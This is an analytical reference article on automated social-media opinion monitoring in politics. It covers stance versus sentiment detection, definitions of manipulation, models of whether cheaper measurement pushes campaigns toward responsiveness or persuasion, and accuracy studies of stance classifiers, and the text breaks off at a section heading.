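# Automated public-opinion monitoring in politics and the risk that it leads campaigns to manipulate opinion

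## What opinion monitoring is, and where persuasion becomes manipulation

Automated opinion monitoring uses software to estimate, from online text or other traces, what a population thinks and how that changes. Parties, candidates and advocacy groups use it alongside polls. A pollster asks a thousand people a question, while a monitoring system analyzes what many thousands have already written, unprompted, about a mask rule or a carbon tax. *Establishing Infodemic Management in Germany* recounts that businesses were monitoring social media for mentions of their brands and competitors well before public bodies took up the practice. It is still called social listening, the name businesses used.

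A campaign can use the resulting estimate to bring its programme closer to what people want, or to find wording that will win support for the programme it already has. Campaigns exist to persuade, and persuasion covers any attempt to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is harder to define, but whether a campaign has engaged in it depends on how it used the estimate.

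### How a monitoring system works

An analyst starts by choosing keywords. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) studied what users of Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, think of new data centres. Six search phrases, in British and American spellings, found 966 posts in 455 forums, and forums named after the phrases supplied 291 more. Other systems collect posts continuously. *CognitiveSky* (2025) describes one that monitors the public feed of the social network Bluesky and keeps posts that match a list of English expressions. The German platform in *KI4Demokratie* (2025) gathers posts daily on 500 keywords chosen by human experts. The choice of keywords biases the results. For example, a search for "mask mandate" misses people who write "muzzle", most of whom dislike masks.

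The next step is to clean the data. Koyama and colleagues removed duplicates, posts about video games, short posts that drew little response and posts with no comments, which left 798 of the original 1,257. The World Health Organization built a much larger system during the pandemic, which processed about 215 million posts between December 2020 and February 2022. White, Gombert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Using Machine Learning Technology (Early Artificial Intelligence–Supported Response With Social Listening Platform)* that the system leaves out retweets so that a viral opinion weighs no more than an obscure one. That choice is defensible, but a campaign trying to spot a wave of anger early might well keep them.

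Cleaning should also remove bots, which are accounts run by software, but this has become harder. Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, used to score how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. Its public use fell from roughly 520 checks a day in June 2023 to none by early July, after Twitter tightened access to its data, according to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026). The tool returned in September 2024 with past scores only. Cruder rules are still available. *Censorship in Democracy* (2024) treats an account as a possible bot if it is in the top quarter for tweets per day and the bottom quarter for "reputation", meaning its followers divided by the sum of its followers and the accounts it follows. Such a rule will also flag real people who tweet often and have few followers relative to the number of accounts they follow.

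The system then classifies each remaining post. For the data-centre study, two reviewers first agreed on rules, and a language model applied them. Posts that raised worries about water, electricity, cost or health counted as "against", and posts that mentioned a benefit or pushed back against opponents counted as "favor". Under these rules, someone who would welcome a data centre with a better cooling system could easily be counted as "against", and the finished chart would not show this.

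Last, the software adds up the labels by day, place or group. The choice of denominator can change the political message. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) sorted 8.3 million tweets about COVID-19 lockdowns and found 2.1 million in favour, 1.4 million against and 4.8 million neutral or irrelevant. Lockdowns had 60% support among tweets that took a side but 25% among all the tweets, and an adviser could accurately report either number to a candidate.

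A dashboard then shows the totals as charts that update as new posts arrive. The WHO's version breaks conversations down by country, topic and gender, and *World Health Organization's Early AI-supported Response with Social Listening Platform* adds that it separates questions, complaints and praise. White and colleagues intend it to inform policy, communications and emergency response, so the same dashboard serves both policymakers and the people who write public messages. The charts describe groups, however, and judging individuals is less reliable. *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse* (2025), which tracked a decade of posts about vaccines, describes language models as suitable for finding broad trends in stance but warns against using them alone to judge individual posters. A campaign that wants a list of persuadable people has a clear reason to ignore that warning.

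### Tone and position

These dashboards show two kinds of label that people often confuse. Sentiment analysis sorts a text by its emotional tone: positive, negative or neutral. Stance detection sorts it by whether the author is for, against or neutral toward a named target, such as a person, policy or claim. Aldayel and Magdy (2021), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, write both as functions. The basic sentiment function takes only a text, whereas the stance function takes a text or a user and also requires a target.

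Suppose someone posts, "Three people on my bus with no mask, coughing over everyone. Selfish and disgusting." The tone is plainly negative, but the stance toward a mask mandate is just as plainly favourable, so a campaign that measures only tone will count this supporter as an opponent. If the target is instead the bus company's handling of the rule, the same post probably counts as "against".

In real posts, too, tone can differ from the position taken. Aldayel and Magdy cite a tweet that calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat, which is negative in tone but supports the claim that climate change is a real concern. Of the climate tweets they examined, half were negative in tone, while 59% supported that claim. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) points out that VADER, a widely used sentiment dictionary, has a name that refers to emotion, while its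 makers also describe it as a tool for "opinion mining". A politician looking at a chart labelled "sentiment" therefore has to ask whether it plots emotion or opinion.

The oldest methods for assigning these labels use word lists, which give each word a score and average the scores across the text without identifying what the author is talking about. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) gives an example in which "good" scores 0.7 and "very" multiplies the next word's score by 1.15, so "very good" scores 0.805.

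Trained models learn from examples instead. For *Dutch General Public Reaction on Governmental COVID-19 Measures and Announcements* (2020), researchers labelled some tweets by hand, trained one classifier on masks and another on social distancing, and used them to label the rest. Later versions adapt a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, but they still need labelled posts. In *Human Behavior in the Time of COVID-19*, Lyu, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023) describe one such collection of 6,133 tweets about masks, stay-at-home orders, school closures and Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease official.

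An analyst can now give a large language model the target and the post and ask for a label. Griswold and colleagues also tried adding four worked examples to the prompt, and having the model explain its score and then reuse the explanation. Prompting matters to campaigns mostly because it lowers the cost of tracking a new issue, which once meant labelling a new set of posts and now takes a one-sentence prompt. Running a commercial model over millions of posts is still expensive, as *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) notes, but a local party rarely has that many to read.

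### Surveys and simulated voters

Surveys are another way to estimate opinion besides analyzing social media posts. They question a sample chosen to resemble the population, so they can reach people who never post. Asking is becoming harder to separate from persuading in surveys too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that American campaigns were trying out AI text messaging to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them.

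Some researchers replace real respondents with simulated voters, a method called silicon sampling. A language model receives a persona, such as a woman in her thirties, fills in a questionnaire as that person, and repeats this for many personas. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared six models with two large surveys of Americans. They measured how closely each real respondent's full set of answers matched that of the nearest simulated respondent. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a crude generator that drew each answer separately from the overall distribution of human answers to that question. A simulated electorate can therefore match the percentages on each question even when its members' combinations of answers don't resemble those of real people.

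Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, has drawn up rules for parties considering simulated focus groups. He told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a party should not use them to learn how people feel or how they make sense of politics. It may use them to test a message or a position, if the stakes are low and the simulation is good enough. This advice is a sensible guard against error, but it also means that parties would use the cheapest tool only for the part of campaigning that is closest to selling.

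### Two definitions of manipulation

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), a book on American politics in the 1990s, the political scientists Jacobs and Shapiro use John Zaller's definition of manipulation, by which politicians manipulate the public when they move people to opinions "they would not hold if aware of the best available information and analysis". Whether persuasion counts as manipulation then depends on the opinions it produces, so a campaign may change as many minds as it likes, provided that well-informed people would hold the same opinions.

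The weakness of Zaller's test is that nobody can observe what a voter would think if well informed. Somebody has to decide what the best information is, and information settles only part of a question such as how much liberty to trade for safety. *Do politicians pander?*, a reply to the book, stresses voters' severe ignorance of public policy. If that is right, the opinions people hold before any campaign reaches them may also fail the test, and a politician who changes those opinions could be moving people closer to what they would think if they knew more.

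*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation by its method, as hidden influence that deliberately steers someone's decision by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Persuasion, in the paper's narrower sense, offers reasons that people can weigh. Coercion removes options openly. Lying is a kind of manipulation because it plants a false belief without the victim noticing. Nudges, which are small changes to the setting in which people choose, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label is not, while putting the salad at eye level plausibly is, though it may still be justified.

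This test also has a weakness, because campaigning is never wholly transparent. Voters know that an advertisement is meant to win their vote, but not that software chose its wording. Susser and colleagues ask whether people could easily become aware of the influence if they tried to understand it. That helps, but people could still disagree about any particular advertisement.

The two definitions cover different wrongs. If a health ministry pays anonymous accounts to post accurate facts about vaccines, people may end up with exactly the opinions they would hold if well informed, but the ministry has hidden its role. A candidate who sincerely repeats a badly misleading figure on television leaves viewers worse informed without hiding anything. A message that meets either definition should count as manipulation.

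### Four uses of one dashboard

A party in a regional election might use a dashboard to track posts about a rule requiring masks in shops. The dashboard might show that most posts that take a side favour the rule, and that the angriest opposition comes from shop workers, who resent having to enforce it.

The party could change its policy so that inspectors, not cashiers, deal with customers who refuse. This is ordinary politics, and neither definition applies, because the party has changed its own position and not the voters' opinions. Jacobs and Shapiro even object to calling this "pandering" and prefer "political responsiveness". The party can still misread the public. *PolicyPulse* (2025), which describes a tool that summarises Reddit discussions for policy researchers, acknowledges that Reddit's users do not mirror the general population. A party that relied on them might respond to an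 unrepresentative group, but that would not be manipulation.

The party could also choose a different issue. The dashboard shows more worry about hospital waiting lists than about masks, so the party spends its last fortnight on hospitals. This is agenda-setting: changing which issues people think about, rather than what they think about them. Agenda-setting can serve the public when it brings citizens' concerns to officials, and *Using machine learning to build public policy agenda from social media conversations* (2026) proposes a partly automated pipeline for this. Campaigns more often choose issues on which they are already strong. Jacobs and Shapiro describe a related tactic, priming, in which politicians keep stressing one consideration so that people judge a proposal by it, as Republicans did with "big government". Both tactics are ordinary politics, because they happen in the open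 and rivals can raise issues of their own. That becomes disputable when a party raises one subject chiefly to keep voters from learning about another.

The main disagreement is over rewording the message. Suppose the party keeps its rule and learns from the dashboard that "protecting shop staff" goes down better than "mandate". Jacobs and Shapiro call this crafted talk and regard it as the typical abuse of opinion research. They quote the consultants Frank Luntz and Dick Morris, who admitted using polls "to reshape your argumentation for the program so that the public supports it". But finding better words can also inform people. *From digital voices to vaccine choices* describes work that began with UNICEF and Sudan's government tracking online talk about COVID-19 vaccines. The work aimed to learn why few women accepted the vaccines and to raise that number. A fair way to judge a reworded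 message is to ask whether it would still work on someone who knew what the new wording leaves out. "Protecting shop staff" passes if the rule does protect them, but fails if the staff are the ones who must confront customers and the slogan works only because other voters don't know that.

The last use is to split the audience. Microtargeting means using data about small groups to send them different messages, and it is not manipulation in itself. A party that tells commuters about buses and farmers about fertiliser, all from one published programme, is only telling each group what is relevant to it. But Susser and colleagues would count it as manipulation to pick out anxious people and play on their anxiety if the targets could not easily see what was being done to them, even if every word was true.

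There is no such doubt about contradictory messages. If the party promises shop workers that the rule will end and promises the parents of sick children that it will stay, at least one group holds an opinion of the party that it would change if it saw the other group's message. The scheme depends on the groups not seeing each other's messages, so it fails both tests.

Covert messages fail the hidden-influence test by design. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), a survey of what people think of such techniques, lists fake social media posts that seem to come from a candidate's supporters as a separate practice from tailored advertising. If our party invented a group called Shop Workers for Masks and had software write its posts, readers would take them for the views of shop workers. Unless the bot filter caught them, the dashboard would count them that way too, and the party's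 measure of public opinion would soon include its own posts.

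## Theory: why measuring opinion might lead a campaign to shape it

The party with the mask dashboard could use its charts to follow its voters or to try to change their minds. Political scientists have two accounts of which it will choose. In the responsiveness account, politicians who know more about what people want do more of it, because they need votes. In the crafted-talk account, politicians already know which policies they want, and better knowledge of opinion mainly helps them sell those policies. Both accounts date from the era of telephone polls, but neither depends on how a campaign estimates opinion.

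### Following the voters

The responsiveness account starts from competition for the median voter, the person with half the electorate on either side. Suppose voters differ only in how strict a mask rule they want. If one party sits at the strict end and its rival moves close to the middle, the rival wins everyone whose preference is closer to its position. Both parties therefore have a reason to move toward the middle, and a party that misjudges where the middle lies loses votes. Better measurement lets the party correct the mistake, which moves its programme toward the public.

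*Elite Political Ignorance*, by Elmendorf and Wood, cites studies finding that candidates and officials misperceive the electorate, although they are commonly seen as specialists in learning what voters prefer. If politicians depart from voters' preferences because they don't know them, monitoring should bring them closer.

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter wrote a working paper on correcting American officials' biased perceptions of public opinion, and summed up their view in a New York Times article headed "Politicians Don't Actually Care What Voters Want". According to a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Is it accurate to say, "Politicians Don't Actually Care What Voters Want"?* (2020), Jonathan Weinstein wrote an extended commentary on problems he found in the paper. Testing how officials respond to information also could not establish the headline's claim, because an official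 who cares what voters want may still ignore a poll out of distrust, or because the party's activists would punish anyone who acted on it.

### Selling the policy

Those activists are central to the crafted-talk account. Jacobs and Shapiro say politicians want both to enact the policies they favour and to win re-election. Moving toward the public helps with re-election, but it requires politicians to compromise their convictions and risks alienating the committed supporters who volunteer, give money and decide primary elections. Crafted talk offers politicians a way to keep the policies they favour and lose fewer votes over them.

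The impeachment of President Clinton shows how much politicians can risk by compromising. Nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed impeachment and favoured a formal reprimand instead. Republican leaders in Congress allowed no vote on the reprimand and pressed on to a Senate trial, even though the party lost House seats in the 1998 elections. Moderates in the party who might have objected feared a primary challenge and the loss of donations. According to Jacobs and Shapiro, the leaders also expected well-tested presentations to win the public over eventually, but the presentations never did.

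That failure fits a pattern that Jacobs and Shapiro stress as much as the manipulation itself. Politicians can change how people see a specific new proposal, but they have little effect on settled values such as support for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Opponents of a proposal have an easier job because they only need to raise doubts. Support for Clinton's health care plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, as both sides campaigned and the press covered the fight. Jacobs and Shapiro also note an exception. Politicians do yield to public opinion when a presidential election is close and ordinary voters are paying attention, as they did when they raised the minimum wage in the summer of 1996.

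The way governments organised their polling may have inclined them to promote their policies rather than reconsider them. *The rise of presidential polling* traces how Kennedy, Johnson and above all Nixon built what it calls a "public opinion apparatus" inside the White House that both collected opinion data and ran extensive public relations. Staff whose job is to promote a policy will tend to ask which description people like best, and rarely whether the president should drop it.

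### What three presidents polled

Druckman and Jacobs (2015), in *Who governs?*, looked for crafted talk in the private polls, confidential White House memos and other archived papers of Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Reagan. They conclude that the presidents made policy largely without regard to most citizens' views and in favour of affluent and well-connected insiders. They also find that the presidents primed the public to think about the presidents' own personal qualities, and often ignored opinion on policies that had not caught the public's attention.

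The Reagan papers allow the closest look. For an earlier study, *Segmented Representation*, Druckman and Jacobs (2007) gathered the White House's poll results and coded Reagan's public statements from 1981 to 1988 on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative). They grouped each month's statements into 98 policy areas and tested whether a statement followed the most recent poll on the same subject, provided the White House had held that poll for at least a month.

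The pollsters concentrated on particular groups. They reported separate figures for independents, high earners, Baptists or Catholics in 71% of the results on domestic issues, and for Republicans in 99% of the results on defence spending. The White House added and dropped questions as events and its own plans changed, so its polling budget shows whose opinions it thought were worth paying to measure.

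Reagan's statements moved with the opinions of some of these groups much more than with those of the public as a whole. On taxes, government spending and Social Security (public pensions), general opinion had some influence, but the opinion of high earners had far more. On family values and crime, Baptists' views were the only statistically significant influence, and Catholics' views had no systematic effect. Across domestic issues, independents' views had more influence than the general public's. On defence spending, his statements moved with Republican opinion and in the opposite direction from the opinions of independents and Democrats.

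This looks like responsiveness, though only to the groups the White House wanted in its coalition. But the study measures what Reagan said, and a president who only wanted to sound responsive would have said the same things. The direction of influence is also uncertain. The White House separated out the figures for groups it was already courting, so the polls may have refined a strategy that advisers had already chosen.

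White House records describe polls as a guide to coming decisions, but Druckman and Jacobs found that the staff did not use them systematically to measure the effect of Reagan's own statements. The feedback loop, in which a campaign measures opinion, sends a message, measures again and adjusts, was therefore incomplete. Automated monitoring makes measuring again almost free, whereas a second national poll was expensive in 1982.

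In interview answers excerpted by the news site MinnPost, Druckman and Jacobs say that "presidents cannot manipulate public opinion as they'd like". Johnson's overconfidence in his ability to change public opinion drew him deeper into Vietnam. Reagan proposed making Social Security voluntary but reversed himself when polls revealed a backlash, as the responsiveness account predicts. Druckman and Jacobs expect that later presidents used polls in much the same way, but acknowledge that they had no access to the Obama White House's internal records.

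### Objections from Somin and others

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, stressed voters' ignorance in his reply to *Politicians Don't Pander* and argued that the book's own case studies show public opinion constraining politicians more than its thesis allows. His argument has considerable merit. Clinton's health plan failed after the public turned against it, and after his party's heavy losses in the 1994 elections he moved toward the centre on welfare and the budget. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books called that shift "a major qualification, to say the least" to the book's thesis, and added that because both parties now have the same rhetorical tools, neither has become much better at getting its way.

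Somin suggested instead that when politicians do get away with ignoring the public, it may be because most voters don't know what the policy is. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate on a later book of his, explains that a single vote almost never decides anything, so each voter gains little from studying policy and it is rational to stay ignorant. A politician can ignore such voters' wishes without using clever wording to win them over. Somin also objects that following the public more closely may be impossible or unwise, because its wishes often contradict one another. For example, a majority can want lower taxes, better hospitals and a smaller deficit all at once.

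*That Same Old Song*, a reply to Somin's later book, accuses him of a fallacy of composition for inferring the quality of the public's judgment from the ignorance of individuals. It argues that collective opinion is steadier and better informed than most of the people who make it up, and that lies and misleading rhetoric from officials deserve more of the blame. Somin has answered, in The Volokh Conspiracy, that the rise of Donald Trump and similar politicians has shaken faith in such "miracles of aggregation". Aggregation works when individual errors point in different directions and cancel out. A successful campaign of crafted talk pushes many people's errors the same way, so the defence of collective opinion is weakest against the very practice that Jacobs and Shapiro criticise. They accept that leaders may sometimes defy ill-informed opinion, as Nixon did in opening relations with China,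 but object that politicians now do it routinely and without explaining themselves.

In *Guise and Pols*, his review of the book for The American Prospect, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich raised a problem for both accounts. He argued that people have seldom worked out what they want on complex issues, particularly when the choice requires a painful sacrifice, and that political leaders help shape the choices voters eventually make. If he is right, politicians often have no fixed public preference to follow or override.

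In *Who Leads Whom?*, Canes-Wrone studied presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that when they appeal to the public over a policy, the pressure on Congress moves the outcome toward majority opinion. But presidents rarely cater to the public unless they already agree with it. This evidence suggests that a president with good polling would campaign on the popular items in an existing agenda, which is less than full responsiveness but far from manipulation.

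### What monitoring does to the costs

A small model, made for this reference, shows where the two accounts differ. Its numbers do not come from any real campaign. Suppose a campaign stands g points from the public on some issue. It can move its own position by x points at a cost of a·x² and move opinion by y points at a cost of b·y², and together these must close the whole gap, so x + y = g. The costs are squared because each further point is harder to gain than the last. Each further concession annoys more activists than the one before, and the voters who are easiest to persuade are won over first.

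Replacing x with g − y gives a total cost of a(g − y)² + b·y². This is lowest where one more point of persuasion costs as much as one more point of concession, which happens when a(g − y) = b·y. The cheapest split is therefore

y = g·a/(a + b).

With g = 10, the costs divide the work as follows.

| Cost of moving position (a) | Cost of moving opinion (b) | Position moves | Opinion moves | Total cost |
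|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | ¼ | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| ¼ | 1 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| ¼ | ¼ | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

If the cost of persuasion falls to a quarter of its original level and nothing else changes, the campaign concedes 2 points instead of 5. If both costs fall in the same proportion, the split between persuading and conceding doesn't change. The split depends on the ratio of a to b, and monitoring can change either cost.

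Monitoring lowers b by showing which wording is well received and by whom. Suppose the public consists of two groups of equal size, one of which costs a to persuade and the other a quarter of that. A campaign that cannot tell the groups apart has to push both equally, and its best plan moves average opinion 6.2 points. A campaign that can tell them apart does best by moving the easier group four times as far as the harder one, which moves the average 7.1 points. The gain comes entirely from knowing where to spend, since no voter has become easier to persuade.

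The same kind of knowledge can lower a. In the mask example, handing enforcement to inspectors would meet the shop workers' objection with little compromise of the party's principles. Without the data, the party might have thought it could only keep the rule or scrap it. But monitoring can also raise a. Committed supporters tend to post a lot, and a leader who sees their anger in real time after every hint of compromise may well decide that compromise would do too much damage.

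Monitoring also shows a campaign how far it is from public opinion. If a and b are equal, a campaign that believes the gap is 4 points when it is really 10 will move 2 points toward the public and try to move the public 2 points toward itself. Once it learns the true gap, each figure rises to 5. Correcting politicians' misperceptions would then make them both more responsive and more manipulative, so an observer could find evidence for either account.

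Campaigns can also leave r points of the gap open and accept the lost votes, a loss of c·r². The 10 points then divide among x, y and r in proportion to 1/a, 1/b and 1/c, so each takes 3.3 if a, b and c are equal. A coming election raises c. If c quadruples, the open gap shrinks to 1.1 points while concession and persuasion each grow to 4.4. The rise in concession fits the pre-election exception in the crafted-talk account, but the model also predicts more persuasion. Ignorant voters, as Somin describes them, lower c. If c falls to a quarter of its original value, the campaign leaves 6.7 points open and closes only 1.7 each through concession and persuasion. Politicians who ignore the public may thus have found persuasion cheap, or may have found that voters were not checking their positions. Only the first kind would spend heavily on messages.

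### Models of cheap persuasion and of attention

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models the long-run effects of AI making persuasion cheaper. In it, a ruling elite chooses between two policies in each period and can enact one only with majority support. Chance events determine which policy the elite wants, so it may want the opposite one in the next period. It can shift the share of people who support a policy, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones, as in the model above.

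In Kunievsky's model, if an elite with no rival changes public opinion at all, it moves it toward an even split. Suppose 70% of people support the policy the elite wants today. If it wants the other policy tomorrow, it will have to shift 20 points of opinion to get a majority, whereas from 52% it would have to shift only 2. Because a divided public is easier to swing, the elite may pay to divide people even when most of them already agree with it. Kunievsky proves that opinion moves toward an even split faster when persuasion is cheaper.

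In the second version, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, and each would overturn the other's majority whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Each therefore has reason to build a majority that is too expensive to overturn, a position Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region. As an illustration, suppose winning a policy is worth 1 and shifting a fraction s of the public costs 25s². A shift of 20 points then costs 1, so support of 70% is safe. If the cost of persuasion falls to a quarter, the safe level rises to 90%, and below about 16% of the original cost even unanimous support is not safe. In his simulations of a long contest, expensive persuasion leaves a cohesive public in place, while very cheap persuasion drives opinion to an even split because neither side can deter the other. Rivals can therefore be relied on to restrain each other only while persuasion stays fairly expensive.

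Kunievsky's paper cannot show whether monitoring leads to responsiveness or crafted talk, because he assumes that elites never adjust their preferred policy to suit the public. His model therefore has no counterpart to the cost called a above. He also assumes that elites know the state of opinion exactly, so monitoring cannot improve their knowledge. By polarization he means an even division of support, which need not involve hostility between the two halves. He does not assume that the elite is selfish, and a well-meaning government trying to build support for a good policy faces the same incentives.

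Other campaign models hold the candidates' positions and the voters' opinions fixed, and let candidates compete over which issues voters weigh most heavily. Suppose a party stands 10 points from the public on masks and 2 points on hospitals. Voters who give the issues equal weight see an average distance of 6. If the party gets them to put four-fifths of the weight on hospitals, the distance drops to 3.6, even though neither the party's policies nor the voters' opinions of them have changed. Jacobs and Shapiro (1994), in *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, studied Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign in these terms and argued that candidates treat issues and personal image as parts of a single strategy. Campaigns with a dashboard may find shifting voters' attention the most tempting approach, since tracking how much people talk about each issue is one of the simpler things the software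 does. The cost model doesn't cover this approach because it includes only one issue.

All these models also assume that the campaign knows what persuasion costs. Jacobs and Shapiro found that both the Clinton White House and the Republican Congress that followed overreached because they trusted too much in their own powers of persuasion. Suppose a campaign 10 points from the public believes that b is a quarter of a when the two are really equal. It concedes 2 points and spends what it thinks will move opinion by 8. Opinion moves only 4 points, so the campaign ends up 4 points short and has conceded less than it would have if it had known the true cost. A dashboard full of friendly posts after every new slogan could easily produce that error if most of the posts come from existing supporters. Theory alone cannot establish the true values of a and b, or show that campaigns weigh them in this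 way at all.

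## Accuracy tests: what stance and sentiment tools measure

Most published tests of stance and sentiment tools check whether the software gives posts the same labels that human readers gave them. They don't measure how closely a dashboard's charts follow real opinion, which affects how badly the dashboard can mislead a campaign. Finding out whether the readers were right requires asking the people who wrote the posts.

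### Asking the authors

Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared people's tweets with their survey answers. They used data from the COVID States Project, an online survey that questioned about 20,000 Americans in each wave from April 2020. At the end, the survey invited people to give their Twitter handle, and 14% did. The researchers removed handles that clearly belonged to someone else, such as @Google, which left 15,160. Of these, 7,943 had sent at least one tweet. The researchers then used keywords to find tweets about Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines.

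The study converted each person's survey answers into a position for, against or neutral on each topic. People counted as against masks if they called them ineffective or said they followed the advice to wear one "not at all closely". People who followed it closely counted as for masks, and the rest as neutral. By this measure, 66% of respondents were for masks, 15% were against and 18% were neutral. On vaccines, the neutral group was the largest, at 44%.

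Because a random sample of tweets would have come mostly from the heaviest users, the researchers sorted people on each topic by position and by how often they tweeted, which made 36 groups. They took one tweet from each of up to 40 people per group, for a total of 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets. Two of them read each tweet, judged whether its writer was for, against or neutral, and noted their confidence. A third settled disagreements.

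They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was at least 0.7 for tweets where at least one of the two readers was very confident. These made up 72% of the mask tweets but only 39% of the lockdown tweets. For the other 61% of lockdown tweets, alpha was 0.40, too low for the labels to be reliable.

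Some of the trouble came from tweets about home-schooling, which made up about 6% of the lockdown tweets and were mostly from exhausted parents. One person in the sample had retweeted a popular post that began "Staying at home with kids is more stressful than going to work". A reader who has to choose a side could easily mark that as opposition to lockdowns, yet many of these parents supported lockdowns on health grounds. A party that counted them as opponents might campaign to end a rule they wanted to keep instead of offering the help with childcare they needed.

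Readers' labels nearly always matched the survey answers of people who opposed Trump, supported masks or vaccines, or felt strongly about lockdowns in either direction. But recall, the share of a group that the labels correctly identify, was near 0% for neutral people on all four topics. Readers mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no clue about the person's view.

Even when neutral people are excluded, about 30% of the users whom readers labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump. But labels of pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown matched users' survey answers more than 90% of the time.

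The 30% figure comes from a sample designed to hold similar numbers of mask supporters and opponents, so it does not apply directly to the public. If readers labelled nearly all supporters correctly, a 30% error among "pro-mask" labels means they mistook roughly 43% of opponents for supporters. In the survey's real mix of 66 supporters to 15 opponents, misread opponents would make up only about 9% of the "pro-mask" labels. A campaign would then count its supporters fairly accurately but find little more than half of its opponents.

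Timing explains part of the mismatch. Most of the mask surveys took place in May and June 2020, while most of the mask tweets came from July onward. Some people who had said in the survey that they would refuse a vaccine later tweeted about getting one. But a person's answers in two survey waves agreed more often than their answers and tweets did, regardless of the time between them, so changes of mind cannot fully explain the mismatch. Joseph and colleagues suggest that Twitter's left-leaning users and its social norms affect what people are willing to post there. They also argue that people seem to tweet only once they have made up their minds, which makes Twitter a poor place to watch individuals change them. Tweets therefore reveal little about undecided people, whom campaigns care about most.

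The survey is also an imperfect standard. The researchers chose the cut-offs that turned answers into positions, and different cut-offs would have changed the size of the neutral group. The mask questions covered effectiveness and behaviour, so a person who wore a mask every day but opposed a legal mandate would have counted as pro-mask.

### What classifiers learn from labelled tweets

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data. If readers supplied those labels, a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would repeat the readers' mistakes, finding almost no neutral people and mistaking the same opponents for supporters. Testing it on more tweets labelled in the same way would not reveal these mistakes, because the test labels contain them too. Developers could instead train on survey answers, or give the software more than one post by each author. But most research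 labels messages rather than people, which *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) attributes largely to the difficulty of getting information about users.

The standard method for building a labelled collection comes from *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016), a contest for stance-detection systems. The organisers searched Twitter for hashtags that signalled support or opposition, deleted the hashtags, and had at least eight people label each tweet. The labellers judged fewer than 1% of the tweets neutral, so the organisers merged neutral with "no clue" into a class called "neither". They also dropped tweets on which fewer than 60% of labellers agreed. This raised average agreement from 73% to 82% but removed the difficult posts that a campaign's software would still have to label.

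One of the contest's targets was the statement "Climate Change is a Real Concern". Of its 564 tweets, 395 were used for training, and only about 15 of those (3.8%) opposed the statement. The organisers scored systems by the average of their F1 scores for "favour" and "against". F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a system finds most of the posts in a class and rarely puts other posts in it. Labelling every climate tweet "favour" scored 42.1. The winning system scored 41.6 on climate, and the best score by any entrant was 54.9. Early climate classifiers could therefore barely recognise opponents, whatever their overall score.

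Glandt, Khanal and colleagues (2021), in *Stance Detection in COVID-19 Tweets*, applied this method to the pandemic and produced the collection of 6,133 tweets mentioned earlier. Hashtags alone were unreliable, since some people who wrote #WearADamnMask were saying they would not wear one. Three paid workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers kept those on which at least two agreed about stance. On Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, the workers reached 0.82 for stance but 0.60 for tone. This is a problem for sentiment analysis, the simpler and more widely sold tool, because it measures tone, which people agree about less.

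Among the mask tweets, 74% expressed an explicit opinion about masks, but only 23% of the tweets on stay-at-home orders expressed one about the orders. Joseph and colleagues' readers struggled with lockdowns for similar reasons. The researchers had also chosen roughly equal numbers of mask tweets with supportive and hostile hashtags, so the 39% that opposed masks is not an estimate of public opposition.

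In *A Stance Data Set on Polarized Conversations on Twitter*, Mutlu, Oghaz and colleagues (2020) labelled more than 14,000 tweets by their stance on whether hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, worked against COVID-19. Lyu and colleagues describe a vaccine project in which only 16% of the first 2,000 labelled tweets contained a relevant opinion. The team then used its model to find tweets likely to contain one. This saves labour, but it gives the model few examples of the irrelevant posts that make up most of a live feed.

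Newer climate collections go beyond short English tweets. *MMDS-Bench* (2026) cites MultiClimate, which covers videos, and *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) cites ClimateMiSt, which combines stance with misinformation. *DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual three labels with two scales from 1 to 9, one for how negative or positive a text is toward its target and one for how agitated it is. In English-language texts about the environment, "climate change" scored 3.1 on the first scale, which largely reflects worry about it, not doubt that it is real.

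In those English texts, three language models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2) typically missed the average human rating by 1.6 to 1.8 points, while a single human rater typically missed it by about 1.7 on the first scale and 2.2 on the second. The models were about as accurate as one more human rater, and telling mild support from strong support would take several raters.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

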